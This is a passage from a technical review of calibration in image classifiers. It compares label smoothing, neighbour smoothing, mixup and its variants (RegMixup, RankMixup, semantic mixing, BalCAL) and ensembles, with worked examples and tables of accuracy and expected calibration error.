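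| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.045 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.016 |

FeDLaS improved plain label smoothing in four of the six cases and made it worse in two, both with a ResNet-101. It improved the margin method in all six, but on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet the gains were only 0.001 to 0.003. Average accuracy hardly changed.

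Tuning again favoured the new method, because Bahavan and colleagues chose β and the speed of the running average on validation data but kept ε at 0.1 for CIFAR-100 and 0.05 for the other datasets. Some of the improvement over plain label smoothing might therefore disappear if ε were fixed at a better value.

### Smoothing predictions between neighbours

Horowitz and Gal's method, NeSCal, keeps one-hot targets and smooths the network's predictions instead. Partway through training, it finds each training image's ten nearest neighbours according to the last hidden layer. It then adds a penalty to the loss for differences between an image's predicted probabilities and those of its neighbours, and gradually reduces this penalty as training continues.

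Every method was tuned on validation NLL, so the experiments also retest the margin method against a tuned baseline. The table shows the resulting ECEs.

| Dataset and network | One-hot | Label smoothing | Margin method | NeSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.059 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
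| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.082 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.058 | 0.046 | 0.027 | 0.020 |

Label smoothing had a lower ECE than both newer methods in three of the five cases, but both had a lower NLL than label smoothing in all five. Label smoothing also had a higher NLL than one-hot training in three cases, including the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50, where it had cut ECE by three-quarters. It had a better Brier score than one-hot training in all five, so how well label smoothing performs depends partly on the score used.

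Horowitz and Gal's theory helps explain why NeSCal does better on NLL than on ECE. Averaging two neighbours' predictions can reduce errors that differ between them, but it can't remove an error they share, such as uniform overconfidence. Label smoothing acts directly on that shared error. Horowitz and Gal also tuned NeSCal more extensively, trying at least 30 combinations of starting epoch and penalty strength, compared with two values of ε for label smoothing.

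## How does mixup change the confidence a network is trained to give?

Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount and does not change the images. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion, so the more evenly two images are mixed, the softer their label is. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *mixup* to make networks more accurate and less prone to memorizing their labels. They did not measure calibration, which Thulasidasan and colleagues studied two years later.

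Each training step works like this:

1. Draw a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1 from a Beta(α, α) distribution.
2. Pick two training examples at random, with inputs x_i and x_j and one-hot targets y_i and y_j.
3. Average the inputs and the targets with the same weight: x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j and ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j.
4. Train on the cross-entropy between the network's output for x̃ and the target ỹ.

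Suppose λ = 0.7, x_i is a photograph of a cat and x_j is a photograph of a dog. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the cat photograph and 100 in the dog photograph has a brightness of 170 in the blend. The blend looks like a cat with a faint dog laid over it, and its target is 0.7 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0 for fox.

If the network gives this blend probabilities of 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox, the gradient on the logits is (0.144, −0.186, 0.042). Training therefore lowers the cat logit, even though the blend is mostly cat, and raises the dog logit. The best gap between the two is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The fox logit has no finite optimum, because its target is 0 and training keeps pushing it down. Label smoothing would give fox a small positive target in every example, whereas mixup gives it a positive target only when the cat is mixed with a fox.

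### How evenly the images mix

The parameter α controls how even the blends are. The weight λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, whose density is proportional to (λ(1 − λ))^(α−1). With α = 1 the density is constant, so every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With α = 0.2 it is U-shaped, and most weights fall close to 0 or 1. One image has more than 0.9 of the weight in about 67% of blends with α = 0.2, compared with 20% with α = 1. The share of weights between 0.3 and 0.7 is 13%, compared with 40% with α = 1.

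Mixup approaches ordinary training as α approaches zero, and every blend approaches half and half as α grows. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, values from 0.1 to 0.4 worked best and large values made the network underfit.

### Soft targets and straight lines

Most mixup targets have an entropy above zero, so the training loss cannot reach zero. For the blend with λ = 0.7, the loss cannot fall below 0.61, the entropy of the target. Widening the cat–dog gap too far increases the loss on this blend, which does not happen with one-hot targets. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) shows that the average mixup loss on a balanced training set also has a minimum, which for ten classes is about 0.20 when α = 0.2 and 0.45 when α = 1.

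Because mixup also chooses pairs and weights at random, the network almost never sees the same picture twice, which makes labels harder to memorize. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tested this by replacing 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. After ordinary training, the network got only 0.28% of the replaced labels wrong, so it had memorized nearly all of them. With mixup at α = 8, it got 86% of them wrong. This setting mixes pictures much more strongly than people normally do, so the effect at α = 0.2 is presumably smaller.

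Mixup also constrains the network's predictions between training examples. As λ falls from 1 to 0, the target shifts linearly from cat to dog, and the network is trained to shift its probabilities in the same way. Ordinary training doesn't include these blends, so a network could switch from 0.99 cat to 0.99 dog halfway, or predict fox somewhere in between. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tested blends of CIFAR-10 training images and found that the mixup network less often predicted a class that belonged to neither image. Its outputs also changed less sharply with the input.

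*MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (Guo, Mao and Zhang, 2018) describes mixup as a constraint on the network away from the data manifold, the small set of pixel combinations that look like real examples. The constraint can still matter for real test images, because they always differ somewhat from the training images. If a network's output changes gradually, the network will probably be less certain about an image some distance from anything it trained on.

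Both effects depend on mixing the labels as well as the images. When Thulasidasan and colleagues mixed only the images, they gave each blend the one-hot label of the image with the larger weight. This removed both the soft targets and the requirement that the network's outputs change linearly between images.

### Shrinking towards the average, plus noise

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, split mixup into two parts that are easier to compare with label smoothing. They start from the fact that 0.3 cat plus 0.7 dog is the same blend as 0.7 dog plus 0.3 cat. We can therefore always treat the image with the larger weight as the main one and the other as its partner. Let λ̄ be the average of the larger weight, and let x̄ and ȳ be the average input and target over the training set. Averaged over all partners and weights, the main image and its target become

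x̄ + λ̄(x_i − x̄) and ȳ + λ̄(y_i − ȳ)

Both have moved towards the average of the dataset. Each blend is this shrunken pair plus a random perturbation that averages zero. For the cat with α = 1, λ̄ is 0.75. If cats, dogs and foxes are equally common, the shrunken target is (0.833, 0.083, 0.083). The λ = 0.7 blend had the target (0.7, 0.3, 0), so the perturbation to its target is (−0.133, 0.217, −0.083).

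With balanced classes, ȳ gives each class a probability of 1/K, so the shrunken target equals the label-smoothing target with ε = 1 − λ̄.

| α | Average larger weight | Matching ε | Shrunken target for the labelled class, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

Mixup at α = 0.2 softens the labels about as much as label smoothing at the usual ε = 0.1, and mixup at α = 1 softens them much more.

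Mixup differs from adding ordinary noise because its perturbations to the image and the label are correlated. When a blend contains more dog than average, its target does too. Carratino and colleagues approximate the loss for small perturbations and find that the perturbations act as a penalty on the network's Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each input value. Mixup pulls the Jacobian towards that of a good linear model, whereas dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, pulls it towards zero.

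With two classes, the strength of this penalty includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. The factor is about 0.05 at p = 0.95 but only 0.0001 at p = 0.9999, so the penalty nearly vanishes when p is very close to 0 or 1. Softened labels keep p away from these extremes, and Carratino and colleagues suggest that this is why mixing images works less well when the labels aren't mixed too.

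Wang, Li and colleagues, in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, trained networks using only parts of mixup. One version kept the shrinking but dropped the noise, and another mixed the labels but not the images. Both made networks less confident than two versions that kept one-hot labels, one mixing only the images and the other mixing only examples from the same class. This fits the view that mixup lowers confidence mainly by changing the labels.

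### Where the likeness to label smoothing ends

Valdenegro-Toro describes mixup as label smoothing that depends on the instance. This is a useful description of the targets, but mixup also moves the training images closer to the average image. With α = 1, the network learns to give a probability of about 0.78 to images that are, on average, at three-quarters of their normal distance from the average image, whereas test images are at the full distance.

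A mixup network's test confidence depends on how it extrapolates from mixed images to unmixed ones. If the logit gaps grew in proportion to the distance from the average image, the gap for a ten-class network would rise from 3.4 to 4.6, and its confidence from 0.78 to 0.92. A network trained with label smoothing at ε = 0.25 would stay at 0.78. Real networks need not extrapolate this way, so the ε values in the table are a poor guide to a mixup network's test confidence.

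Carratino and colleagues propose shrinking each test image towards the average image, as mixup does to the training images, then running the network and dividing the logits by λ̄ to undo the shrinking of the labels. With balanced classes, the division amounts to temperature scaling with T = λ̄, except that α determines the temperature, which is 0.75 for α = 1. The method generally improved accuracy and calibration on ordinary CIFAR test images.

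In some models, the effects of shrinking the inputs and shrinking the targets cancel completely. If we fit a straight line by least squares, moving all the inputs and targets a quarter of the way to their respective means leaves the line unchanged. Carratino and colleagues prove that mixup has no effect on linear least-squares regression. Label smoothing would flatten the line because it moves only the targets.

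A small example in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) shows that the cancellation is no longer exact with cross-entropy. The input is either −1 or 1, and the label is positive a quarter of the time at −1 and three-quarters of the time at 1. Ordinary logistic regression learns exactly those probabilities, 0.25 and 0.75. Mixup with α = 1 adds training points between the two inputs, where the target probabilities lie on a straight line. A logistic curve cannot fit that line exactly, so its best slope changes, but this only lowers the upper probability from 0.75 to about 0.748. Label smoothing with the matching ε of 0.25 would lower it to 0.69.

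*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) proves that, under mild conditions on the data, minimizing the mixup loss also minimizes the ordinary training loss, although it constructs a dataset where this fails. A very flexible network could therefore output 0.7 and 0.3 on the cat–dog blend and still give "cat" a probability of 1 on the unmixed cat photograph. Label smoothing rules this out because it sets the photograph's target below 1.

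Mixup does make that solution hard to reach. On a blend of two classes, the logit gap that minimizes the loss is ln(λ/(1 − λ)), which is 2.2 at λ = 0.9 and 4.6 at λ = 0.99, and becomes infinite only at λ = 1. The network's logit gap would therefore have to grow ever more steeply as the input approached each training image. Networks whose outputs vary smoothly will tend to fall short of the gap required there, which is probably a large part of why mixup lowers their confidence in practice.

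### A model in which mixup corrects overconfidence

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, prove that mixup can lower ECE in a simple setting. Two classes, labelled +1 and −1, are equally common. The inputs of each class are normally distributed in a round cloud, centred on w* for one class and −w* for the other. There are n training examples. Each input has d values, and we can set the variance of each value to 1.

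The classifier estimates the centre by averaging y_i x_i over the training examples. Calling this estimate ŵ, it gives class +1 the probability

1 / (1 + exp(−2 ŵ·x))

This would be exactly right if ŵ equalled w*. But every one of the d coordinates of ŵ contains some estimation error, and together these errors add about d/n to its squared length. The estimate is too long and points partly in the wrong direction, so the scores ŵ·x are too extreme. To get the true probability, we have to multiply each score by roughly

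r = ‖w*‖² / (‖w*‖² + d/n)

When d is tiny compared with n, r is close to 1 and the classifier is nearly calibrated, but when the two are comparable, r is well below 1 and the classifier is overconfident. Bai and colleagues found a similar dependence on d/n in logistic regression.

Mixup multiplies ŵ by approximately 1 − t, where t is the average of 2λ(1 − λ). When λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, t = α/(2α + 1), so α = 1 multiplies every score by about 0.67. This is the right correction if ‖w*‖ = 1 and d/n = 0.5. The table shows a prediction to which the ordinary classifier gives a confidence of 0.90 and the classifier trained with mixup at α = 1 gives 0.81.

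| d/n | True probability | Ordinary confidence minus truth | Mixup confidence minus truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | +0.09 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | +0.15 | +0.06 |

Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove that when d and n are comparable, some choice of Beta distribution gives mixup a lower ECE than ordinary training. When d/n approaches zero, any fixed amount of mixup makes ECE worse, because there is no overconfidence to remove. They also show that, for well-separated clouds, adding a small amount of mixup to ordinary training lowers ECE by more when d/n is larger. In their experiments with fully connected networks on CIFAR images, mixup lowered ECE in the larger networks and could raise it in small ones, which is consistent with these results.

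The theory leaves out much of what happens in a deep network. Its classifier comes from an averaging formula, so the theory doesn't cover how further training raises the logits after a network has fitted the labels. Like Bai and colleagues' theorem, it cannot separate the effect of a larger network from that of more complex inputs. An extension covers inputs that are a complicated function of such clouds, but it assumes we can already undo that function almost perfectly. The theorem guarantees that a suitable α exists, but choosing it would require estimating how far apart the classes are.

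In this model, mixup shortens ŵ but hardly changes its direction, so nearly all predicted classes stay the same. It has the same effect as temperature scaling with T = 1/(1 − t), or 1.5 at α = 1. The theorem explains how mixup can be better than doing nothing, but it gives no reason to prefer mixup to temperature scaling.

### When a blend looks like something else

Mixup is based on the assumption that a blend of examples from two classes should have a blend of their labels. This assumption fails when the blend looks like a real example of another class. Guo, Mao and Zhang call this manifold intrusion and illustrate it with handwritten digits. A "1" laid over a "5" can look much like an "8", but mixup gives it a target that is half "1" and half "5".

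If a mixup blend coincides with a real example, no classifier can satisfy both targets, so the network has to compromise, which affects its confidence. Suppose a certain picture is a real "8" in 80% of its appearances in training and a blend of "1" and "5" in the other 20%. The loss is lowest when the network gives "8" a probability of only 0.8, however clear the digit is.

Thulasidasan and colleagues link this to the underconfidence they saw at large α, where blends lie further from the original images. This may be the cause, but the softer targets at large α would lower confidence even if no blend resembled a real image.

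How often intrusion happens seems to depend on the data. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) measured how close blended CIFAR-100 images came to other classes inside a ResNet-18. The average distance was about the same for five mixing methods, and the paper suggests that blends usually land in empty regions because real images fill so little of the space. This is weak evidence that intrusion is rare, because the comparison does not show how far apart real images of different classes are. However, *GenLabel* (2022) found that leaving out the intruding blends improved accuracy on several real OpenML datasets.

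The obvious remedy is to choose the blends more carefully. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) favours pairs of examples that are close together, because a blend of distant examples is more likely to leave the region of its own class. Guo, Mao and Zhang instead train one extra network to choose the range of mixing weights for each pair, and another to distinguish blends from real images. Their method, AdaMixUp, had a lower error rate than standard mixup on all eight image datasets they tried.

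On seven of those eight datasets, AdaMixUp learned mixing weights close to 0.5. By contrast, *inversedMixup* (2026), which turns blended text back into readable sentences, had GPT-4o judge 100 of these sentences and found intrusion less often when one of the original sentences dominated the blend. The results may differ because AdaMixUp penalizes any blend that looks real. It avoids a blend of 0.95 cat and 0.05 dog because the image still looks like a real cat, even though the target is almost right and the blend does little harm. The results may also differ because a half-and-half blend of two photographs rarely looks like a photograph of anything, while a sentence halfway between two others can easily be a sensible sentence about a third subject.

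## What does mixup do to accuracy and calibration error?

Mixup usually makes image classifiers more accurate, and with a small α it usually lowers ECE as well. With α = 1, most of the accuracy gain remains, but many networks become so underconfident that their ECE is higher than after ordinary training with one-hot targets.

### The 2019 experiments

Thulasidasan and colleagues tested mixup on STL-10, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They trained ResNets and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, for 200 epochs and compared mixup with one-hot training, label smoothing and the entropy penalty. Mixup generally had the lowest ECE. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18.

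| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-hot | 95.12% | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup, α = 0.4 | 96.16% | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup, α = 1 | 96.04% | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-100 | One-hot | 78.28% | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup, α = 0.5 | 79.57% | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup, α = 1 | 79.54% | 0.091 |

Accuracy rose by about one percentage point at both values of α. The improvement in ECE at the smaller α is less certain. On CIFAR-10 it was only 0.004. On CIFAR-100, the paper also reports an ECE of 0.047 for what appears to be the same mixup network, with the same accuracy of 79.57%, which would barely improve on 0.049.

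The increase at α = 1 is much larger, and Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute it to underconfidence. If these networks were underconfident in every bin, their average confidence was about 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.70 on CIFAR-100.

With text, mixup improved a small convolutional network's calibration on all three datasets tested. Averaging the words of two sentences makes no sense, so mixup averaged the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the network.

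### Choosing α

When Thulasidasan and colleagues increased α, the overconfidence error fell steadily. ECE fell at first, was lowest for α between 0.2 and 0.4, and then rose. The overconfidence error did not rise too because it ignores underconfident bins.

Ni and colleagues ran a similar sweep with a WideResNet-28-10 in 2025. The first row is ordinary training.

| α | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | SVHN accuracy | SVHN ECE |
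|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 0.064 | 70.8% | 0.216 | 95.1% | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 94.3% | 0.024 | 75.5% | 0.085 | 95.3% | 0.017 |
| 0.3 | 94.8% | 0.034 | 77.2% | 0.026 | 95.2% | 0.069 |
| 0.5 | 94.6% | 0.060 | 76.9% | 0.040 | 94.8% | 0.094 |
| 0.8 | 95.2% | 0.102 | 77.6% | 0.061 | 94.9% | 0.115 |
| 1 | 94.9% | 0.099 | 76.8% | 0.064 | 94.9% | 0.132 |
| 2 | 95.4% | 0.125 | 75.9% | 0.086 | 93.9% | 0.131 |

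Ordinary training left the most calibration error on CIFAR-100, where mixup reduced ECE at every α tested and worked best at α = 0.3. On SVHN, only α = 0.1 reduced ECE. Mixup with α = 0.5 cut ECE by four-fifths on CIFAR-100 but nearly tripled it on SVHN. As with label smoothing, the right strength depends on how overconfident the network would be without mixup.

Tuning α for accuracy can therefore make calibration much worse. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate setting in the table also has the highest ECE. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2023) reports a clearer trade-off on CIFAR-100. With a ResNet-34, raising α from 0.1 to 1 increased mean accuracy over four runs from 76.0% to 78.1%, but also increased mean ECE from 0.031 to 0.119.

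A high ECE doesn't always mean the probabilities are worse overall. On CIFAR-10, Bouniot and colleagues' network had an ECE of 0.123 when trained with mixup at α = 1, more than three times the 0.037 from ordinary training. Its Brier score was about the same, 0.085 against 0.089 for ordinary training, because it made fewer mistakes.

### Mixing the images but not the labels

More varied images alone do not seem to explain why mixup improves calibration. Thulasidasan and colleagues tested a version that mixes only the images and keeps the one-hot label of the image with the larger weight. On several datasets and networks, it did not bring the calibration benefit of full mixup.

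The result shows that blended images are not enough to improve calibration, at least with these labels, but it leaves open whether soft targets would be enough on their own. The test may also hide a real benefit from the more varied images. A blend of 51% cat and 49% dog gets a target of 1 for cat, so the network learns to be certain about a picture that nobody could classify with certainty, and this may raise its confidence.

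Bouniot and colleagues did find such a benefit when they mixed only the inputs and kept one-hot labels:

| Training (ResNet-34) | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.037 | 0.130 |
| Images only, α = 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Images and labels, α = 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| Images only, α = 1 | 0.019 | 0.099 |
| Images and labels, α = 1 | 0.123 | 0.119 |

At α = 0.1, mixing only the images gave about half of the improvement on both datasets. At α = 1, it gave a lower ECE than full mixup, because full mixup's soft targets pushed confidence too low. Soft targets therefore seem to affect confidence more than mixing the images does, but both have an effect.

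### Longer training and ImageNet

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs to check whether mixup only delays the growth in confidence that comes with long training. ECE showed no upward trend with mixup. The training loss went to zero without mixup but stayed well above zero with it, as expected with soft targets.

The results on ImageNet were less consistent. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and the larger ResNeXt-101 until the correct class was among the five most probable for 93% of images. Mixup gave better calibration than label smoothing on the ResNeXt-101 but not on the ResNet-50. Mixup also gave accuracy about 0.4 percentage points higher than the other methods.

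### How often mixup beats ordinary training

In several later papers, researchers retrained networks with mixup as a baseline for their own methods. *RankMixup* (Noh, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports this baseline for nine combinations of network and dataset. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports it for another nine and uses α = 0.2 in its main comparison. The table leaves out the sweeps over α.

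| Source | Comparisons | Mixup lowered ECE | Where mixup raised ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noh and colleagues | 9 | 7 | CIFAR-10: ResNet-101 (0.036 to 0.069), WideResNet (0.027 to 0.031) |
| Bouniot and colleagues | 5 | 4 | Tiny-ImageNet: ResNet-101 (0.040 to 0.055) |
| Ni and colleagues, April 2025 | 5 | 3 | SVHN: WideResNet (0.033 to 0.038); Tiny-ImageNet: ResNet-101 (0.025 to 0.040) |
| Ni and colleagues, August 2025 | 9 | 8 | CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 (0.041 to 0.043) |

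Mixup lowered ECE in 22 of these 28 comparisons. These include all 13 where ordinary training gave an ECE above 0.05, but only nine of the 15 where ordinary training gave 0.05 or less. One of the 13 is doubtful because the August paper reports two ECEs for mixup with a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, 0.033 and 0.075, and the ECE for ordinary training, 0.055, lies between them.

Mixup raises accuracy more dependably than it lowers calibration error. Three of the papers give accuracy for each network, and mixup raised it in 17 of their 19 comparisons, usually by 0.4 to 3 percentage points. Ni and colleagues saw gains of up to six points, but their networks were unusually inaccurate without mixup.

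Mixup lowers ECE less reliably when many of the labels are guesses. *CalibrateMix* (Rahman, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) studied semi-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones that it labels itself. Adding random mixup to three such methods lowered ECE in 14 of 18 comparisons with at least 25 labelled images per class, but in only five of 12 with four per class. In the worst case, on STL-10, ECE rose from 0.132 to 0.217. Rahman and colleagues argue that mixing spreads the network's wrong labels across more training examples.

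The paper's own method, CalibrateMix, always mixes a labelled image with an unlabelled one, and an easy image with a hard one. It measures difficulty by how far the logit of the assigned class has been above the others during training. In the STL-10 case, CalibrateMix gave an expected calibration error of 0.124.

### RegMixup and RankMixup

RegMixup (2022) was designed to keep mixup's accuracy without its underconfidence. It trains on the unmixed images with ordinary cross-entropy and adds the mixup loss as a second term. The one-hot targets on the unmixed images should keep confidence from falling too far, even when the mixed images are close to half-and-half blends.

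RankMixup, from Noh and colleagues, drops the mixed labels altogether. They argue that 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog may be the wrong label for a blend, but that a network should at least be less confident about the blend than about the original cat. The network trains on one-hot labels for the unmixed images, with a penalty of

max(0, c_blend − c_original + m)

where c is the network's confidence and m is a margin. Noh and colleagues set m to 2 for CIFAR and 1 for Tiny-ImageNet. If c is a probability, as they define it, the difference can never reach such a margin. The penalty then never switches off, and it steadily pushes the two confidences apart. Another version of RankMixup compares several blends and rewards the network for ranking their confidences in the order of their mixing weights.

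Noh et al. and Bouniot et al. both tested these methods with a ResNet-101. The RankMixup figures from Noh et al. are for the version that uses several blends.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy, Noh and colleagues | ECE, Noh and colleagues | Accuracy, Bouniot and colleagues | ECE, Bouniot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-hot | 94.5% | 0.036 | 94.0% | 0.043 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup | 95.5% | 0.069 | 94.8% | 0.022 |
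| CIFAR-10 | RegMixup | 95.0% | 0.048 | 95.9% | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10 | RankMixup | 94.3% | 0.032 | 94.4% | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-100 | One-hot | 77.5% | 0.129 | 74.3% | 0.143 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup | 78.7% | 0.089 | 77.5% | 0.058 |
| CIFAR-100 | RegMixup | 76.9% | 0.042 | 78.9% | 0.067 |
| CIFAR-100 | RankMixup | 76.5% | 0.035 | 77.3% | 0.117 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | One-hot | 66.0% | 0.035 | 65.7% | 0.040 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Mixup | 66.4% | 0.024 | 67.8% | 0.055 |
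| Tiny-ImageNet | RegMixup | 63.3% | 0.034 | 69.8% | 0.102 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | RankMixup | 64.9% | 0.016 | 65.4% | 0.139 |

In Noh and colleagues' experiments, RankMixup had the lowest ECE on all three datasets, but it was less accurate than even one-hot training. In Bouniot and colleagues' experiments, RegMixup was the most accurate on all three, but its ECE on Tiny-ImageNet was more than twice that of one-hot training. They used the official code and hyperparameters for both methods and still got very different results. RankMixup's ECE on Tiny-ImageNet also varied widely between their runs, with a standard deviation of 0.096. Neither method reliably improves on ordinary mixup with a well-chosen α.

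### Mixing similar images more strongly

Bouniot and colleagues' method favours mixing similar images, to avoid blends with wrong labels. They first trained ResNet-34s by mixing only the closer half of the image pairs in each batch, or only the more distant half. Mixing the closer pairs gave better calibration. Discarding too many pairs hurt accuracy, so they kept every pair and varied the mixing strength instead.

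Each pair gets its own Beta(τ, τ) distribution, where τ plays the role of α:

τ = τ_max exp(−(d − 1) / (2 τ_std²))

Here d is the squared distance between the two images in the network's last hidden layer, divided by the average for the batch. Bouniot and colleagues usually set τ_max to 1 and τ_std to 0.25, so a pair at the average distance gets τ = 1. If d is 0.8, τ is about 5 and most blends are close to half and half. If d is 1.2, τ is about 0.2 and one image usually dominates.

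With a ResNet-34 and τ_std = 0.2, this method reached 78.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with an ECE of 0.027. Its accuracy matched that of ordinary mixup at α = 1, and its ECE was as low as ordinary mixup's at α = 0.1. With a ResNet-101, it reduced ECE relative to ordinary mixup from 0.058 to 0.022 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.055 to 0.030 on Tiny-ImageNet, but ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.022 with both methods. The method still needs tuning, since raising τ_std to 0.4 increased the ResNet-34's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 0.076.

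Better labels may not fully explain the improvement. Similar images often belong to the same class, and a blend of two cat images keeps a one-hot target whatever the mixing ratio. Mixing mainly similar images therefore softens the labels less, which would reduce underconfidence even if no blend had a wrong label.

CalibrateMix instead chooses dissimilar images. In Rahman and colleagues' test with four labels per class, this choice made almost no difference on CIFAR-100, where ECE was 0.231 with it and 0.233 without. On STL-10, it lowered ECE from 0.168 to 0.124, but the results without it varied widely between runs.

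### Semantic Mixing

In *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue that overlaid photographs look too unlike real ones to teach a network much about confidence. Their method, Calibration-aware Semantic Mixing, uses a diffusion model to generate pictures of single objects that have features of two classes. A diffusion model generates a picture by gradually removing noise.

The requested mixture is a poor guide to what the picture looks like, so they relabel each one with the help of CLIP. They measure where the picture's CLIP features fall between the average features of the two classes, from v = 0 for one class to v = 1 for the other. The target for the second class is then

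λ = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(v − 1/2)))

where s controls how sharp the labels are. The network trains on real images with cross-entropy and on generated ones with the squared difference between its probabilities and the target.

With a ResNet-50, Luo and colleagues report an ECE of 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and 0.013 on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. The corresponding figures for mixup, which match those of Noh and colleagues, are 0.029, 0.087, 0.019 and 0.071. Accuracy was also higher than with mixup on all four datasets. Further tests on CIFAR-100 help to explain the improvement:

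| Extra training images | Loss on the extra images | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup blends | Cross-entropy | 78.5% | 0.087 |
| Mixup blends | Squared error | 78.9% | 0.025 |
| Generated mixtures | Cross-entropy | 78.9% | 0.025 |
| Generated mixtures | Squared error | 78.8% | 0.013 |
| Generated images of one class, one-hot labels | Squared error | 79.2% | 0.108 |

Changing only the loss, with no generated images, closed most of the gap in ECE between ordinary mixup and the new method. The last row is also a fairer test of soft targets than Thulasidasan and colleagues' experiment, because the generator made each image to match its one-hot label. These extra images gave the highest accuracy in the table but also the highest ECE.

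The choice of s may account for some of the remaining improvement. On CIFAR-100, Luo and colleagues used s = 2.3, so a generated picture that matches one class's average exactly gets a target of only 0.76, close to the network's accuracy of 0.79. They chose s using validation data, which let them tune the network's overall confidence as well as the quality of its labels.

### Correcting confidence during training

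Ni and colleagues (April 2025) directly correct the confidence of networks trained with mixup. Their method, BalCAL, adds a second output layer with fixed weights and takes a weighted average of its probabilities and the usual layer's. After each epoch, it adjusts the weighting so that confidence on the training set is as close as possible to δ times the training accuracy. They recommend a δ between 0.91 and 0.99 to allow for lower accuracy on new images.

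Ni and colleagues tested six values of α. Adding BalCAL to mixup kept ECE between 0.011 and 0.017 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.024 to 0.125 for mixup alone. On CIFAR-100, ECE with BalCAL stayed between 0.017 and 0.029, and accuracy was about the same as with mixup alone or slightly higher. The method relies on some advance knowledge of the problem. Ni and colleagues expected underconfidence whenever α was above 0.1, so they made the second output layer more confident for those values.

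## What happens when label smoothing, mixup and ensembles are combined?

Label smoothing, mixup and averaging the outputs of several networks all lower confidence. If one of these methods removes most of a network's overconfidence, adding another can make it underconfident. Suppose average confidence is 0.06 above accuracy, and two methods each lower confidence by 0.05. Either method alone shrinks the gap to 0.01, but together they leave confidence 0.04 below accuracy.

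The effects of label smoothing and mixup add up in this way because both soften the target. With ten classes, label smoothing at ε = 0.1 and mixup at α = 0.2 each give the main class a target of about 0.91 on average. Smoothing the mixed labels as well lowers this average to 0.83, which label smoothing alone would reach at ε = 0.19.

### Averaging networks that disagree

An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks, usually copies of one design trained from different random starting weights. Suppose three networks look at the same photograph:

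| Network | Cat | Dog | Fox | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Average of the three | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The networks' confidences average 0.78, but the ensemble's confidence is only 0.67 because network C's top class is dog rather than cat. If C had given the 0.65 to cat instead, the ensemble's confidence would have been 0.78. An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they disagree about the top class.

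Ensembles are also usually more accurate than their members, which widens the gap between accuracy and confidence. If each member's accuracy and average confidence are both 0.80 and the ensemble's accuracy is 0.84, the ensemble must be underconfident by at least 0.04 on average.

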